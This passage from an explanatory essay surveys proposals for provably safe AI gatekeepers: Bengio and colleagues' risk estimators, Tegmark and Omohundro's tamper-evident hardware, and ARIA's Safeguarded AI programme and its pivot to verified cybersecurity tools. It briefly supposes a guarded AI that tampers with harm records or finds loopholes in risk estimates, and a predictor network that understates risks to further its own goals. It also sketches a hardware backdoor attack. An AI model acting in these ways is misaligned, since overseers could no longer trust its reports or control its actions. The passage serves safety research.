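The method also needs accurate records of harm. A theory that predicts when harm occurs and a theory that predicts when someone *records* harm make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of accurate data can distinguish them. If the guarded system ever causes unrecorded harm, the evidence will favour the wrong theory. With a small enough α, the gatekeeper probably keeps both theories until that happens. If the correct theory counts tampering with the records as harm,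 the gatekeeper can try to block the first attempt.

Computing the exact probabilities is impractical for anything much larger than the gambling machine, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate them. They ask how designers could then be sure that the guarded system has not learned to find loopholes in the estimates.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the related worry that the network making the estimates might acquire goals and understate risks to further them. They propose a training method that never rewards the network for the effects of its predictions. They prove that, under stated assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a network that understates risks in the coordinated way that serious harm would require. They measure harm by the probabilities that ideal reasoning would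 reach from the training data, not by what is true. They explicitly leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. An honest gatekeeper could therefore still permit a harmful action that its data gave it no reason to suspect.

### Hardware that reveals tampering

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the description in its proof. The wiring might differ from the design, or someone might have added a hidden backdoor. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical machines would have to come with intensive and continuous inspection.

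Tegmark and Omohundro propose building much of that inspection into the machine. Their *provably compliant hardware* would check a formal rule before every physical action and would be physically unable to act if the check failed. Its sensors would detect tampering by measuring properties such as temperature, pressure, acceleration and magnetic fields. If the device detected an intrusion, it would warn other devices on its network and erase its secret cryptographic keys. The machine's sensors and actuators might also contain fuses that disable them, so that an intruder could not take them over.

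Keys offer a partial answer to Dickson's question. If only the original device holds a key, and it erases the key when anyone opens it, then a message signed with that key is evidence that the device is intact. The buyer still has to trust the factory. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a published attack that hides a tiny capacitor in a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a backdoor. They suggest protecting the manufacturing process and designing chips that are easier to inspect.

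A correctly signed sensor reading can still be inaccurate. If someone moves a tamper-proof thermometer above a radiator, it will send correctly signed readings that are two degrees too high. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend comparing several sensors, which helps unless they all fail under the same conditions.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker could trigger fuses on purpose to disable equipment. The designer therefore has to make sure the fallback can handle a blown fuse, especially for a walking robot.

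These devices would strengthen the premises that nobody has altered the gatekeeper, its sensors or its actuators. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack, but they present this as a challenge for researchers. Such a proof would also need a model of physical attacks. The hardware would not help the gatekeeper predict how a permitted action affects people nearby.

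### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's programme was a large attempt to settle the question in practice. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be economically valuable in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. According to the programme's funding page, one part was to support a general-purpose workflow for this, but ARIA has cancelled that part.

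Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop the specialised AI that the workflow needed. Advanced AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and many of the necessary abilities seemed likely to arrive soon without ARIA's help. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no applicant.

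Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons for the new direction in the 2026 thesis. One is the speed of AI progress, which led ARIA to move £18 million from training specialised AI to building open-source tools for modelling and proof. The other is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In the interview, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. It would protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

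Neither reason for the change is that researchers tried and failed to build an adequate world model, so the change doesn't show that the critics are right about modelling, nor does it show that they are wrong. A firewall handles digital messages in formats that engineers have defined, so its designers can describe its task far more exactly than they could describe a person's reaction to an email. Success with firewalls would be valuable, but it would be little evidence that Dickson's harder cases can be modelled.

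Ammann still hopes to extend the programme's tools to physical systems in energy, transport and medical devices, including systems that combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup. One team is already working on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA's page on the programme, the team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes, which gives some idea of how much human knowledge a model of even one industry requires.

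Ammann suggests that researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness for scientific models of subjects such as epidemics, ecosystems and the economy. Consistency is not enough for a gatekeeper's proof, because a consistent model of an epidemic can still leave out a way the disease spreads.
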